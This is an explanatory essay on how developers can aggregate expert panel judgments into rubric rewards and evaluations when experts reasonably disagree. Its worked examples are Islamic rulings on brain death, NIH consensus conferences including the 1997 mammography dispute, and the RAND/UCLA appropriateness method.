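# Designing expert panels to supervise AI on questions where experts reasonably disagree

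## What an expert panel does for an AI system

In AI development, an expert panel is a group of qualified people whom a developer asks to judge a model's answers, write standards for them, or give rulings that the model should follow. Physicians, lawyers, ethicists and religious scholars all do this work. The developer turns their verdicts into numbers, which serve either as a reward signal, the quantity that training pushes a model to increase, or as scores in an evaluation, a test that measures how a model behaves without training it. On factual questions, the panel's main duty is to be right. Normative questions, which concern what people ought to do or value, are harder because competent, informed and careful panel members can hear each other out and still disagree. This is reasonable disagreement, and a developer who needs a single number has to decide how to handle it.

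### Two rulings on one question

Suppose a Muslim user tells a chatbot that doctors have declared his father brain dead. A ventilator keeps the father's chest moving, and his heart still beats. The son asks whether his father is dead. The answer matters because, in Islamic law, death allows ritual washing, funeral prayer, burial and the division of the estate to go ahead.

Two councils of Muslim jurists ruled on the matter a year apart and reached different conclusions. The earlier ruling came from an academy of fiqh (Islamic jurisprudence) that belongs to the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, a body of Muslim states. Its council postponed the question in December 1985 because several points were still unclear, then adopted Resolution 17 in Amman in October 1986 (reprinted in International Islamic Fiqh Academy, 2024). The council held that a person has died once physicians confirm either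 that the heart and breathing have stopped completely and irreversibly, or that all brain activity has irreversibly ended and the brain "has entered a state of decomposition". All the legal effects of death then follow, even while machines keep the heart going.

The fiqh council of the Muslim World League, a separate organisation based in Saudi Arabia, met in Makkah in October 1987. Its members heard from the Saudi health ministry and specialist doctors, and read the Amman resolution before deciding. The council ruled that doctors may remove life support once all the patient's brain functions have stopped for good and a committee of three specialists has found the loss irreversible. But under the ruling, the patient does not count as dead in religious law until breathing and heartbeat stop completely after the removal. IslamOnline's *رفع أجهزة الإنعاش عن الميت إكلينيكيا*, a web page about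 removing life support from the clinically dead, carries the Arabic text.

So the son would hear "yes" from Amman, if his father's condition fits the resolution, and "not yet" from Makkah. If he had asked whether the family may let the doctors switch off the ventilator, both would have said "yes". *Islamic ethical perspectives on life-sustaining treatments* (Ghaly, 2022) finds the same agreement among three institutions that define death differently, though it also records a minority of individual scholars who oppose withdrawal even from brain-dead patients. *Shari`ah, Brain Death, and Organ Transplantation* (Grundmann, 2004) notes that the 1986 Amman decision passed by majority, with a small group of persistent objectors, and that neither council can bind anyone.

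The question of whether brain death counts as death may not have a yes-or-no answer. Padela and Rashid (2022), in *Islamic Perspectives on Death by Neurologic Criteria*, place the Makkah decision among views that treat brain death as "unstable life", a state between life and death. On these views, some consequences of death already apply, such as permission to stop life support, but burial and inheritance have to wait.

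### From a verdict to a trained model

Suppose the chatbot's developer has a panel of jurists and physicians. A panel member can write the ideal answer to the son's message for the model to learn to imitate. She can read two answers and say which is better. Or she can write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer, and mark which ones the answer meets.

No panel can read everything a model produces during training, so the developer needs a way to extend the panel's verdicts to answers its members never see. With comparisons, the developer usually uses a reward model, which learns from the experts' choices to predict how good a new answer is. With a rubric, the developer needs a grader, usually a second language model that checks each new answer against the criteria.

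The developer then uses the rubrics to train the model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 study run at the data company Scale AI, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had their model write sixteen answers to each medical question. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored all sixteen against the rubric for that question. An algorithm adjusted the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeated with the next question. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) explains that developers typically add a penalty for straying too far from a reference version of the model, which limits how far training for high scores can distort it.

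A panel's verdicts can be used to test a model as well as to train it. Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, training on about 3,500 of the conversations and holding back 1,000 others for testing. A model trained only to imitate expert answers scored 20.4%, while one trained with the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. When another model wrote the rubrics, the score was 35.9% if that model had reference answers to work from and 32.0% if it did not.

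These results concern a small model from 2025, and the test favours models trained on similar criteria. They do suggest that experts can influence a model very indirectly. A physician's one good answer may become the basis for a rubric of up to twenty criteria that she has never read. Because the same expert verdicts can be used for both training and testing, a high score is poor evidence that the panel was even-handed. If its members all followed Amman, the model would learn the Amman answer and then get full marks for giving it.

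### The rubric as a sum

Gunjal and colleagues compute the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and each w is that criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. In the experiments, an "essential" criterion has a weight of 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3.

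Here is a rubric for the son's question by a panel member who follows the Amman resolution and considers its conditions met. Answer A says the father has died and the family may let the doctors withdraw life support. Answer B says the family may do so, but the father does not count as dead until his heart and breathing stop. It also urges the son to talk to the doctors and a scholar he trusts.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
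|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the son that his father is dead in Islamic law | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tells him that the family may allow the withdrawal of life support | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Urges him to talk to the doctors and a scholar he trusts | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85 | 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50 |

Training on this rubric makes answers like A more common. If a colleague who follows the Makkah council rewrites the first criterion to require the answer to say that the father is not yet dead, A's score falls to 0.35 and B's rises to 1.00. The other two criteria have not changed, and neither panel member has made a mistake. A developer who keeps only one of the two rubrics has chosen between the councils, possibly without knowing it.

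Answer C reports both rulings, explains what they have in common and sends the son to his doctors and his own scholar. It scores 0.50 under either rubric because it never states the verdict that the first criterion requires. Averaging the two rubrics' scores, which is about the simplest aggregation rule (a procedure that turns several judgments into one result), puts C last, behind A at 0.60 and B at 0.75. Many people would call C the best of the three answers, but it comes last because both rubrics include a criterion about the verdict and none about the disagreement.

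Shan and Shao describe variants of this sum. Graders can give partial credit on a criterion instead of 0 or 1, and systems can keep the criterion scores as a list or turn them into a preference between two answers. Shan and Shao also stress that a rubric is ordinary writing, so its wording and layout can change the scores. For example, "Tells the son whether his father is dead" would be a different criterion from either version above, and a grader might well count answer C as meeting it. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results when they gave the grader the whole rubric and asked for one mark from 1 to 10. The explicit sum was more brittle, but it has an advantage for contested questions because anyone can look up which criterion an answer lost points on.

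### Why panel members disagree

When two members mark the same answer differently, the remedy depends on the cause.

Panel members sometimes make mistakes that a colleague can correct. *When can Muslims withdraw or withhold life support?* (Mohiuddin, Suleman et al., 2020) reviews sixteen rulings and, in passing, attributes to both the Makkah and Amman councils the condition that heart and breathing must stop before anyone pronounces death. The Makkah decision contains that condition, but the Amman ruling, Resolution 17, does not. A panel member who relied on the review would mark down a correct account of the Amman ruling, and a colleague who had the text could quickly correct the error.

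In other cases a member lacks information. IslamWeb's *Removing Life-Support Machines from a Brain Dead Person*, an English-language reply to a question much like the son's, quotes the Makkah council's permission to withdraw treatment but omits its closing sentence. The quotation is accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that the council regards such a patient as dead. The son also has not said what the doctors tested, which could matter under Resolution 17. Padela and Rashid point out that hospital protocols for brain death do not call for scans, biopsies or blood markers to verify that the brain is degenerating, although the Amman council made decomposition a condition. Many patients who meet the clinical tests still have some electrical activity in the brain or a working hypothalamus. A jurist who read the resolution literally might decline to call the father dead on the hospital's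 word alone. More facts would narrow that dispute but not settle how literally to read the condition.

Some disagreement remains even after errors are corrected and everyone has full information, because panel members hold different values or read their sources differently. According to Padela and Rashid, all Islamic jurists hold that death is the soul's departure from the body, but they disagree about whether the departure leaves signs that a doctor can detect. Jurists who think it does can take the permanent loss of sentience and voluntary movement as evidence that the soul has gone. Others find no such sign reliable and keep to heartbeat and breathing. Critics of brain death also invoke a maxim of Islamic law that doubt does not remove certainty. The critics reason that the patient was certainly alive, and a diagnosis open to doubt cannot overturn that. The jurists in Makkah had the Amman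 resolution in front of them, so ignorance of the other side does not explain the split between the councils.

These causes are easier to separate in theory than in a panel's mark sheets. Padela and Rashid describe brain death as a "fact-value fusion", in which a medical prognosis (the patient will not regain consciousness) is combined with a judgment that such a life is not worth maintaining. "Irreversible" has a similar problem, because it can refer to functions that will not return by themselves, that medicine cannot restore, or that doctors will not try to restore because they think it would be wrong. Two panel members could both tick "irreversible" and mean different things by it.

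Assigning the question of when a person is dead to one profession does not end the disagreement either. Muhammad Sayyid Tantawi, a former grand mufti of Egypt, considered ascertaining death a medical matter, but Ali Gomaa, who has held the same office, insisted that religious scholars take part. Physicians also disagree. Padela and Rashid cite a national survey of 255 Muslim physicians in the United States in which nearly half did not consider patients who met the neurological criteria legally dead, and half did not consider them theologically dead. If the respondents had American law in mind, those who said the patients were not legally dead were mistaken, because that law accepts the neurological standard. But a statute cannot settle whether the patients were theologically dead.

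### How often clinicians agree

Experts disagree on this scale in mental health as well as in religious law. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped the company with conversations about psychosis, self-harm and emotional dependence on the chatbot. Between them they wrote ideal responses, analysed the models' responses, rated their safety and gave general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses from newer and older models, and found 39 to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic. The company also reported that the experts agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77% of the time.

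OpenAI calls this modest figure "fair" reliability. Two people choosing between two verdicts at random would agree half the time. If most of the responses were good, two people who almost always chose "desirable" would agree far more often than that without reading closely. But OpenAI had picked challenging conversations, so agreement on everyday ones may well be higher. It did not say how many of the disagreements came from mistakes, how many from too little context and how many from different ideas of good care. That breakdown matters more than the percentage because a developer would want to correct mistakes but might want to preserve differences of principle.

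The updated GPT-5 scored between 91 and 97% on automated evaluations of compliance with the company's guides to desired behaviour, while clinicians agreed with one another about three-quarters of the time. These figures measure different things, so the difference between them isn't a meaningful number. Still, the guides very likely take a side on some points that clinicians dispute, since the model can comply with them more often than clinicians agree with one another.

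### Five views of what to do with a split panel

One view is that the panel should deliberate until it finds an answer all its members can accept, as medical consensus conferences have tried to do. Another is that members should rate answers privately and let a count or an average decide. A panel could also rule by majority and publish the dissenters' reasons next to the result, so that the son gets one answer and anyone can see who rejected it and why. The example of some juristic councils suggests that a panel could instead accept several answers as valid, which would let the chatbot tell the son about both Amman and Makkah. The last view is that expertise gives nobody the right to choose between values, and that the choice belongs to the public, the company responsible for the product, or the son.

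## Working until the panel agrees: medical consensus conferences

People who want a panel to settle on one answer usually argue that doctors have to decide what to do for each patient and can't act on a range of expert opinion. In 1997 a panel on breast cancer screening declined to give all women in their forties the same advice. John Glick, director of the University of Pennsylvania Cancer Center, objected that its statement "doesn't help physicians in the field". Ellen Stovall, who ran a national coalition of cancer survivors, said that such panels exist to make recommendations and that this one had made none. Both spoke to The Cancer Letter, whose report, *Mammography Screening For Ages 40-49 Not Supported By Data, NIH Panel Says* (1997), also includes many angrier reactions.

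The need to agree is also supposed to improve the reasoning. In theory, a majority that needs everyone's consent can't ignore the last two dissenters, as it could in a vote. It has to answer them, and they have to offer reasons that other people could accept. But a group that must agree before it goes home can also wear those two down, or weaken its conclusions until nobody objects.

### Three days, one statement

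The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal government's medical research agency, ran conferences on this principle for more than three decades. The first, which NIH dates to September 1977, was about breast cancer screening.

Baratz's *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program* describes how NIH planned a consensus conference, usually over 12 to 15 months. A committee of NIH staff, outside researchers and the future chair drafted four to six questions and nominated the speakers and the panel. Staff searched the literature to make sure that no panel member had published a position on the topic. NIH had earlier tried "balanced" panels, with equal numbers of advocates on each side, but these tended to argue unproductively, so it switched to neutral ones. Panels included researchers, clinicians, statisticians and public representatives, who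 could be lawyers, ethicists or patients.

For a day and a half, experts gave evidence in public, 15 to 30 minutes each, and took questions from the panel and the audience. The panel then withdrew to write a draft, sometimes working into the early hours. On the third morning, the chair read the draft aloud and the audience commented. The panel withdrew again to revise it, then met the press that afternoon.

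NIH staff liked to compare the conferences to a trial. Markle and Chubin (1987), in *Consensus Development in Biomedicine*, repeat the comparison from an evaluation by Wortman, Vinokur and Sechrest. The questions are the charge, the speakers and audience supply the evidence, and the panel is a jury that returns a verdict. The comparison fits the panel, whose members, like jurors, are supposed to have no stake in the result. It fits the speakers less well. Jacoby (1993), in *Consensus Development at NIH*, complains that nobody cross-examined them, because the format gave them no way to challenge one another. At a 1985 conference on chemotherapy for breast cancer, he writes, only the side in favour was well represented. Several chairs were doing research on the topic or had already taken a position. The panels also advised doctors on what to do, which testimony alone can't settle, whereas a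 jury decides what happened.

### The questions NIH left out

One of NIH's criteria for choosing topics was that the outcome should not depend mainly on the panel's "impressions or value judgments". The programme therefore tried to exclude normative disputes before anyone had heard evidence, and its long record of agreement is mostly on other kinds of questions.

The Michigan evaluators counted 84 questions that conferences took up between 1980 and 1982. Three were economic, one was legal and one was ethical. Lawyers, ethicists and other non-medical specialists sat on seven of the twelve panels, but five of those seven received no such questions. Harvard, Johns Hopkins and the Mayo medical school each had someone at more than half of the conferences. Baratz, citing a later paper by the same evaluators, adds that panellists and speakers were often acquaintances of NIH staff.

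That paper also describes a conference on Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous childhood illness. The planners dropped the question of whether aspirin was linked to the illness because there was no scientific answer yet. But audience reactions and some panellists' concerns forced a short passage on aspirin into the statement. Within a year, another federal agency had taken a fairly definite position on the link. These findings make it hard to have much faith in the format for controversial questions.

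The 1983 conference on liver transplants is the best-documented case. Medicare, the federal insurance programme, did not pay for experimental procedures, so a panel that called transplants an accepted therapy would put pressure on the government to pay. The planners nevertheless left cost-effectiveness and patient selection off the list of questions. Harvey Fineberg, a Harvard health-policy expert, told the meeting that most of the fundamental questions were value judgments. He also proposed a randomised trial to compare transplants with conventional treatment. Some panellists reacted very badly, dismissing such trials as unethical. The panel concluded that the operation deserved "broader application". Markle and Chubin argue that money and ethics shaped this conclusion without anyone having to admit it.

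Jacoby regards the same conference as a rare success. He thinks both sides were well represented, the panel had the evidence in good time, and Medicare's decision to pay followed soon after. The two accounts are compatible, because the panel gave the government an answer it could use without anyone having to agree on who should get a liver or who should pay for it.

Jacoby's other complaint, which probably describes a more common failure, is that a panel short of time may write down what is easy to agree on and omit the disputed points it met to resolve. In 1992, for example, a panel endorsed keyhole gallbladder surgery as largely safe when done by a competent surgeon, but gave patients no guidance on how to find one, even though the technique was new and spreading fast.

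NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, how to improve the programme, and a committee reported in 1990. Its detailed advice, in the National Academies' *Recommendations for Program Function*, starts from the fact that "consensus" has no standard definition. It can mean unanimity, a majority or a high enough average score. The committee wanted each panel to choose a definition before deliberating and print it in its statement, along with any well-reasoned minority opinions or a note that there were none. Panels should not force a consensus or report one that did not exist. The committee itself could not agree on whether a panel's chair should help to plan the conference, so it reported the split and the reasons on each side.

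By 1990 only two NIH statements had ever included a minority opinion. Seven years later the total was still two, out of 102 conferences.

### January 1997

The third came from a conference on mammograms for women in their forties. The National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, had stopped recommending routine screening at that age in 1993. New results from Swedish trials then led the institute's director, Richard Klausner, to ask for a consensus conference. The panel heard 32 experts in front of an audience of 1,100 and finished its draft at 3:15 a.m. on the last day. The chair, the epidemiologist Leon Gordis, began reading it out at nine, and people were queuing about ten deep at the microphones before he finished.

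The final text, NIH's *Breast Cancer Screening for Women Ages 40–49* (1997), drew on eight randomised trials. Taken together, they showed no significant difference in breast cancer deaths for the first seven years, then a reduction of about 16% after ten years or more, with a confidence interval from 2 to 28%. Doctors would have to screen about 2,500 women regularly to extend one life. As many as three in ten women who began annual screening at 40 would have an abnormal result within the decade, and mammograms missed up to a quarter of invasive cancers in this age group. The panel concluded that the data did not warrant recommending mammograms for all women in their forties, that each woman should decide for herself, and that insurers should pay if she chose to have one.

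The whole panel accepted this at the end of the conference. In the following weeks two of its twelve members, the radiologist Daniel Sullivan and the gynaecologist Ruthann Zern, changed their minds and wrote a minority report.

There may have been a third dissenter. The Cancer Letter listed thirteen panel members, but the final statement leaves out one of them, Jeanne Petrek, a breast surgeon who had said at the conference that women in their forties should have a mammogram every year. According to a headline published alongside The Cancer Letter's *Senate To NCI*, a panel member had quit over a "one-sided" document. If that member was Petrek, the panel split ten to three, and the official count omits her.

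The two sides hardly differed on the size of the effect. Sullivan and Zern put the reduction in deaths at 17%, one percentage point above the majority's figure. They called it statistically significant, and the majority's confidence interval also excluded zero. But the majority doubted that screening in a woman's forties was responsible for the reduction, since many women in the trials kept having mammograms after 50. Better trials could settle that question.

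In other cases, the two sides agreed on a fact but classed it differently. Mammograms find many cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which never become invasive. The majority counted finding these cases as a possible harm because it could lead to needless treatment, while the minority counted it as a benefit because nobody can tell which cases will spread.

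They also disagreed about how much evidence a recommendation needs. The majority distinguished between advising a relative, advising a patient and advising a whole population of healthy women, and wanted the strongest evidence for the last. Sullivan and Zern saw no such difference, and wrote that if the advice was right for a 45-year-old in the family, it was right for 45-year-old women in general. No trial can settle this disagreement, because how sure experts must be before they tell millions of healthy people to do something is a normative question. It came up despite a rule designed to exclude such questions.

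### The reversal

Klausner criticised the draft on the day it came out. Two weeks later, he told a Senate subcommittee that he agreed with the panel's conclusion but that its draft minimised the benefits of screening and overstated the risks (Klausner 1997, *Mammography Screening for Women Ages 40-49*). He estimated that screening would reduce deaths by about 15%, which would lower a woman's chance of dying from a breast cancer that develops in her forties from 1 in 190 to about 1 in 220.

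The American Cancer Society and the American College of Radiology continued to recommend screening. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Mammography* (1998) contains four hearings held within a month. According to the Congressional Record, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Arlen Specter, told the Senate that he had called a further two-month delay unacceptable.

On March 27 the National Cancer Advisory Board, a presidentially appointed committee that advises the National Cancer Institute, recommended mammograms every one to two years for women in their forties at average risk, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *NCI moves to resolve controversy over mammography screening in 40s* (1997). The Cancer Letter reported that White House and health department officials had pressed for yearly screening. The board's chair, Barbara Rimer, denied that politics had decided the matter, and the board did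 not go as far as the officials wanted, which is some evidence for her claim. Epidemiology Monitor reported that the board voted 17 to 1 without reviewing any new data, but the institute said in a press release that the board had considered updated findings.

The minority report did not change the panel's finding, and it probably did not cause the reversal. The campaign against the finding began while Gordis was still at the lectern, weeks before the report existed. The majority's text did become more balanced. The January draft dismissed the later trial results in a sentence, while the final statement gives the 16% figure, explains why the trials may underestimate the benefit, and adds that nobody has shown that a mammogram's dose of radiation caused a breast cancer. Those changes may have been a response to Sullivan and Zern or to the audience.

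Its clearest effect was on what a reader could learn. A woman of 45 who had only the majority's statement would know that the evidence was uncertain. With both, she would know that two doctors who had studied the same evidence would tell her to have the mammogram, and she could see at which steps they parted from their colleagues. That was worth printing even though it settled nothing. Twelve years later, another expert panel's advice on women in their forties provoked a furious outcry, which is the subject of Lerner and Curtiss-Rowlands (2022), in *Why Was the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 Breast Cancer Screening Recommendation So Objectionable?*

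NIH later tightened the procedure. According to NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program*, panels began receiving a systematic review of the evidence about six weeks before the conference, prepared by a centre working for a different federal agency. For about six weeks after the conference, the same interval in which Sullivan and Zern had their second thoughts, members could correct errors and clarify wording but could not change the findings.

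NIH has since closed the programme. By then other bodies were reviewing evidence and issuing guidelines, so a three-day meeting had less to add. This overlap probably explains the closure better than any one failed conference.

### Keeping only the criteria everyone supports

An AI developer can also require agreement by keeping only the rubric criteria that every panel member supports. Zhu, Xia and colleagues did this in *ConRub-Med* (2026), with language models in place of physicians. For each medical question, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 separately proposed 20 to 30 criteria. A fourth model removed faulty criteria and grouped those that made the same point. The researchers kept a group only if all three models had contributed to it. This left at most ten criteria per question, and they added two general ones on accuracy and appropriateness. They built rubrics for 5,166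 questions. In the full method, a grader gives an answer 1 for each criterion it gets right, 0 for each it leaves out and −1 for each it gets wrong, and the average of these scores is the main part of the reward.

The argument for strictness is that one bad criterion distorts the score of every answer to that question. The results support this, with one exception. Zhu and colleagues trained copies of a small model on the same questions with simple yes-or-no scoring. On the hard portion of HealthBench, the copy trained on consensus rubrics scored 32.7, while the copies trained on one model's rubrics scored between 23.6 and 26.0. But on a test of following instructions, the consensus copy scored 45.3 and the others scored above 80. The full method raised the 45.3 to 74.7. Each version was trained only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

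The researchers also asked two medical experts to check the criteria. They drew 24 questions at random and could use 17 of them. For each one, they paired the consensus rubric with a single model's rubric of the same length and hid from the experts which was which. Each expert judged 136 criteria from each type of rubric. Both rated 99.3% of the consensus criteria clinically relevant, compared with 86.8% and 86.0% of the single-model criteria. Almost all the criteria of both types were medically valid, so the filter seems mainly to have removed criteria that were valid but not clinically relevant.

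Seventeen questions is a small sample, but a bigger problem is that the experts never saw the criteria that the filter had rejected. Their verdict shows that the remaining criteria were good, but not whether the filter had removed anything important. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that requiring unanimity can exclude useful criteria that only one or two models proposed, and that all three models may share an error.

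This kind of agreement also involves no debate among the models, which is supposed to make a conference worthwhile. The accidental omission of a criterion by one model has the same effect as a considered objection.

The son's question about his brain-dead father shows what a unanimity filter can remove. The two jurists' rubrics shared a criterion on withdrawing life support (weight 0.7) and one on talking to the doctors and a scholar (0.3), but disagreed on whether the answer should call the father dead (1.0). The filter deletes that last point. Answer D, which is new in the table, tells the son that the family may allow the withdrawal and urges him to talk to the doctors and a scholar, but doesn't mention whether his father is dead.

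| Answer | Amman rubric | Makkah rubric | Shared criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: he is dead | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| B: he is not yet dead | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C: reports both rulings | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| D: silent on the point | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Answer A scores lower only because it doesn't mention the doctors and the scholar. Adding one sentence about them would raise its score to 1.00 without changing its verdict. The son had asked only whether his father was dead, but the reward would then be the same whether an answer said "yes", said "not yet", described the dispute or said nothing on the question.

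Deleting the criterion doesn't make the model neutral, because its answers on that point will then depend on its earlier training, and nobody on the panel has checked what those answers are. The training method that Zhu and colleagues used compares the rewards of answers to the same question, so a group of answers with equal rewards provides no training signal. They had another model break such ties and instructed it not to base its choice on uncertain claims outside the rubric.

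How much the filter harms a rubric depends on which criteria physicians dispute. If they disagree about whether an answer should mention a rare side effect, dropping that criterion loses little and may well improve the rubric. In the son's case, however, the deleted criterion carried half the total weight. A developer could track the share of weight deleted for each question and send questions with large losses back to the panel.

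Members who can't agree on a verdict may still agree on a criterion about their disagreement, such as "Tells the son that jurists differ on whether his father is dead". The director of the NIH programme allowed for this in his foreword to the mammography statement, writing that sometimes a panel's "consensus is that there is no consensus". If the jurists gave the new criterion the deleted one's weight of 1.0, answer C would score 1.00, B and D 0.50, and A 0.35. But a jurist who is sure of the Amman ruling may see no reason to require that an answer mention the disagreement, and the filter keeps only criteria that appear on every list.

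The discarded criteria are worth saving for that reason. Zhu and colleagues stored the groupings behind their filter, so a developer with the same records could find all the criteria that two of the three models supported and show them to a physician. That would come close to what the Institute of Medicine asked NIH's panels to do in 1990.

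## Private ratings and votes

A panel can guide a developer without reaching agreement. If members write down their judgments before hearing one another's, the developer learns what each member thinks, which may differ from what they would all sign. If the 1997 mammography panel had collected private ratings before drafting began, they would have shown whether the two members who later dissented had doubts from the start.

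People who prefer counting private votes distrust meetings because rank, confidence and speaking order all affect who persuades whom, and none of them makes a person right. Experts also withhold information in meetings. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews earlier research in which groups mostly discussed information their members already shared. A member who knows something the others don't has to explain it from scratch, and risks looking foolish in front of people whose opinion matters to her career.

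The spread of opinion is also a finding. Suppose nine jurists rate, from 1 to 9, how appropriate it is for a chatbot to tell the son that his father is dead. The average is 5 if all nine choose 5, but also if four choose 1, four choose 9 and one chooses 5. A developer needs to know whether the jurists are undecided or firmly split, and the average doesn't show this.

### Delphi

The best-known way to collect judgments without a meeting is the Delphi procedure. Researchers at RAND, a research institute in California, developed it in the 1950s to collect experts' predictions about military, technological and economic developments. A coordinator sends a questionnaire to experts, who answer anonymously. The coordinator then tabulates the answers and reports them back, and each expert answers again. According to Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's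 Manual*, the rounds continue until opinions converge or the answers stop changing much.

Answers in a Delphi exercise are anonymous, so experts can't defer to the most senior person. But they can see what the majority thinks, and may move towards it. The coordinator can't tell whether an expert who does so reconsidered the question because of the figures or was just tired of being in the minority.

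### Nine raters and two rounds

In the mid-1980s, RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) adapted Delphi to medicine. They wanted to measure how many patients had operations they didn't need and how many went without ones they did need. Clinical trials alone weren't enough to measure this, because they rarely cover the full variety of patients doctors see. The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method fills the gaps with experts' ratings. Fitch and colleagues say the method is meant to detect agreement, not to produce it, and so they object to the common description of it as a consensus method.

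The work begins with a review of the evidence, so that all panel members argue from the same studies. Where good trials are lacking, the reviewers include weaker research. Meanwhile, clinicians and researchers write a list of patient scenarios. One describes a patient with disease in two coronary arteries, a weakened heart, a very positive stress test, low to moderate surgical risk, and severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment. Lists have ranged from about 200 to more than 3,000 scenarios. Each patient should fit only one scenario, and the same rating should suit every patient who fits it.

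The standard panel has nine members, though Fitch and colleagues accept any number from seven to fifteen. Organisers ask medical societies for nominations and usually mix specialties. An American panel on heart procedures had three surgeons, three cardiologists who perform catheter procedures, one cardiologist who doesn't, and two internists.

Each member first rates every scenario alone, usually without knowing who else is on the panel. A rating of 1 means that the procedure's expected harms greatly outweigh its benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. Members are told to use their own best judgment rather than guess what other experts would say. A procedure is appropriate if its benefits exceed its harms by a wide enough margin to make it worth doing, leaving cost aside. Each member privately decides how wide that margin must be, which is a value judgment.

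The panel then meets for a day or two. Members receive a sheet that shows how many people chose each number, with their own choice marked. A moderator steers the discussion towards scenarios with scattered ratings, but avoids asking anyone why they differ from the rest. Afterwards, each member rates every scenario again and is free to keep the same ratings.

The meeting is meant to separate real disagreement from disagreement caused by fatigue or misunderstanding. Sometimes the panellists have different patients in mind. Fitch and colleagues give the example of a heart panel whose list put negative and inconclusive stress tests in one category. The members viewed the two results differently, so they split the category and rated each half. Jurists could do the same with the son's question. "The father is brain dead" might become two scenarios, one in which doctors have confirmed that the brain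 is decomposing, as the Amman council required, and another in which they have done only the usual clinical tests. Some of the disagreement would probably disappear, and the rest would be easier to interpret.

In an optional further round, panelists judge which of the appropriate procedures are also necessary. A procedure is necessary if it has a reasonable chance of a benefit that isn't small and a doctor would be giving improper care by not offering it. A rubric needs a similar distinction, because a panel may find it acceptable for a chatbot to mention something without thinking it must.

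### When a panel counts as split

Researchers use the median of the nine final ratings to classify the procedure in each scenario. A median of 7 to 9 makes it "appropriate", 4 to 6 "uncertain" and 1 to 3 "inappropriate". If the panel is badly divided, they classify it as uncertain whatever the median.

Under the older rule for a nine-member panel, there is disagreement when at least three members rate from 1 to 3 and at least three rate from 7 to 9. This doesn't carry over neatly to panels of ten or fourteen, so a team at the Carlos III Health Institute in Madrid developed a test for any size. It compares the range between the 30th and 70th percentiles, roughly the middle two-fifths of the ratings, with a threshold that depends on where that range lies. If P₃₀ and P₇₀ are the two percentiles, the panel disagrees when

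P₇₀ − P₃₀ > 2.35 + 1.5 × |(P₃₀ + P₇₀) / 2 − 5|

The last part of the formula is the distance between the midpoint of the range and 5, the middle of the scale. A range centred on 5 meets the condition if it is wider than 2.35, while one centred further out has to be wider still. Since ratings run from 1 to 9, a panel can meet the condition only if the midpoint lies between about 3.4 and 6.6. The test therefore picks out panels whose ratings straddle the middle of the scale, but not those whose ratings are spread between, say, 6 and 9.

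Suppose the nine jurists give ratings of 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 8, 8 and 8. The 30th percentile lies four-tenths of the way from the third rating to the fourth, and is 3 because both ratings are 3. The 70th percentile lies six-tenths of the way from the sixth rating, 7, to the seventh, 8, so it is 7.6. The range between the two percentiles is 4.6, and its midpoint is 5.3, which is 0.3 from the middle of the scale. The threshold is therefore 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 2.8. The panel disagrees because the range is larger than the threshold.

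In this case the median is 5, so the item would be uncertain anyway. If the fifth jurist changes her 5 to a 7, the median becomes 7, which by itself would make the item appropriate. But the range and the threshold stay the same, so the test overrides the median and the item remains uncertain, which prevents one undecided jurist from deciding the result for a divided panel.

| Nine ratings | Median | Range | Threshold | Disagreement? | Class |
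|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine 5s | 5 | 0 | 2.35 | No | Uncertain |
| 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 8 | 5 | 4.6 | 2.80 | Yes | Uncertain |
| 2, 2, 3, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 | 7 | 4.6 | 2.80 | Yes | Uncertain |
| Three 2s, six 8s | 8 | 3.6 | 4.15 | No | Appropriate |
| Two 2s, seven 8s | 8 | 0 | 6.85 | No | Appropriate |

The choice of test changes the result for the row with three 2s. Under the older rule, those three jurists would have been enough to make the item uncertain. The Madrid team chose 2.35 and 1.5 because those values best reproduced the older rule's results. The match was close: across 5,566 scenarios, the formula missed 21 disagreements identified under the older rule and added 75. Fitch and colleagues defend both kinds of difference. For the missed disagreements, they question whether a panel with most of its ratings at one end is really in disagreement. For the added ones, they give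 the example of a twelve-member panel in which six people rated from 1 to 3 and six from 6 to 8. This counted as disagreement under the formula but not under the older rule, because only two ratings were above 6.

If seven of nine panelists agree, the final class never shows the other two's dissent, however strong it is. The same is true of two dissenters among twelve, so Sullivan and Zern's objections to the mammography statement would not have appeared in the final class. A developer who wants to know about small minorities has to keep the individual ratings.

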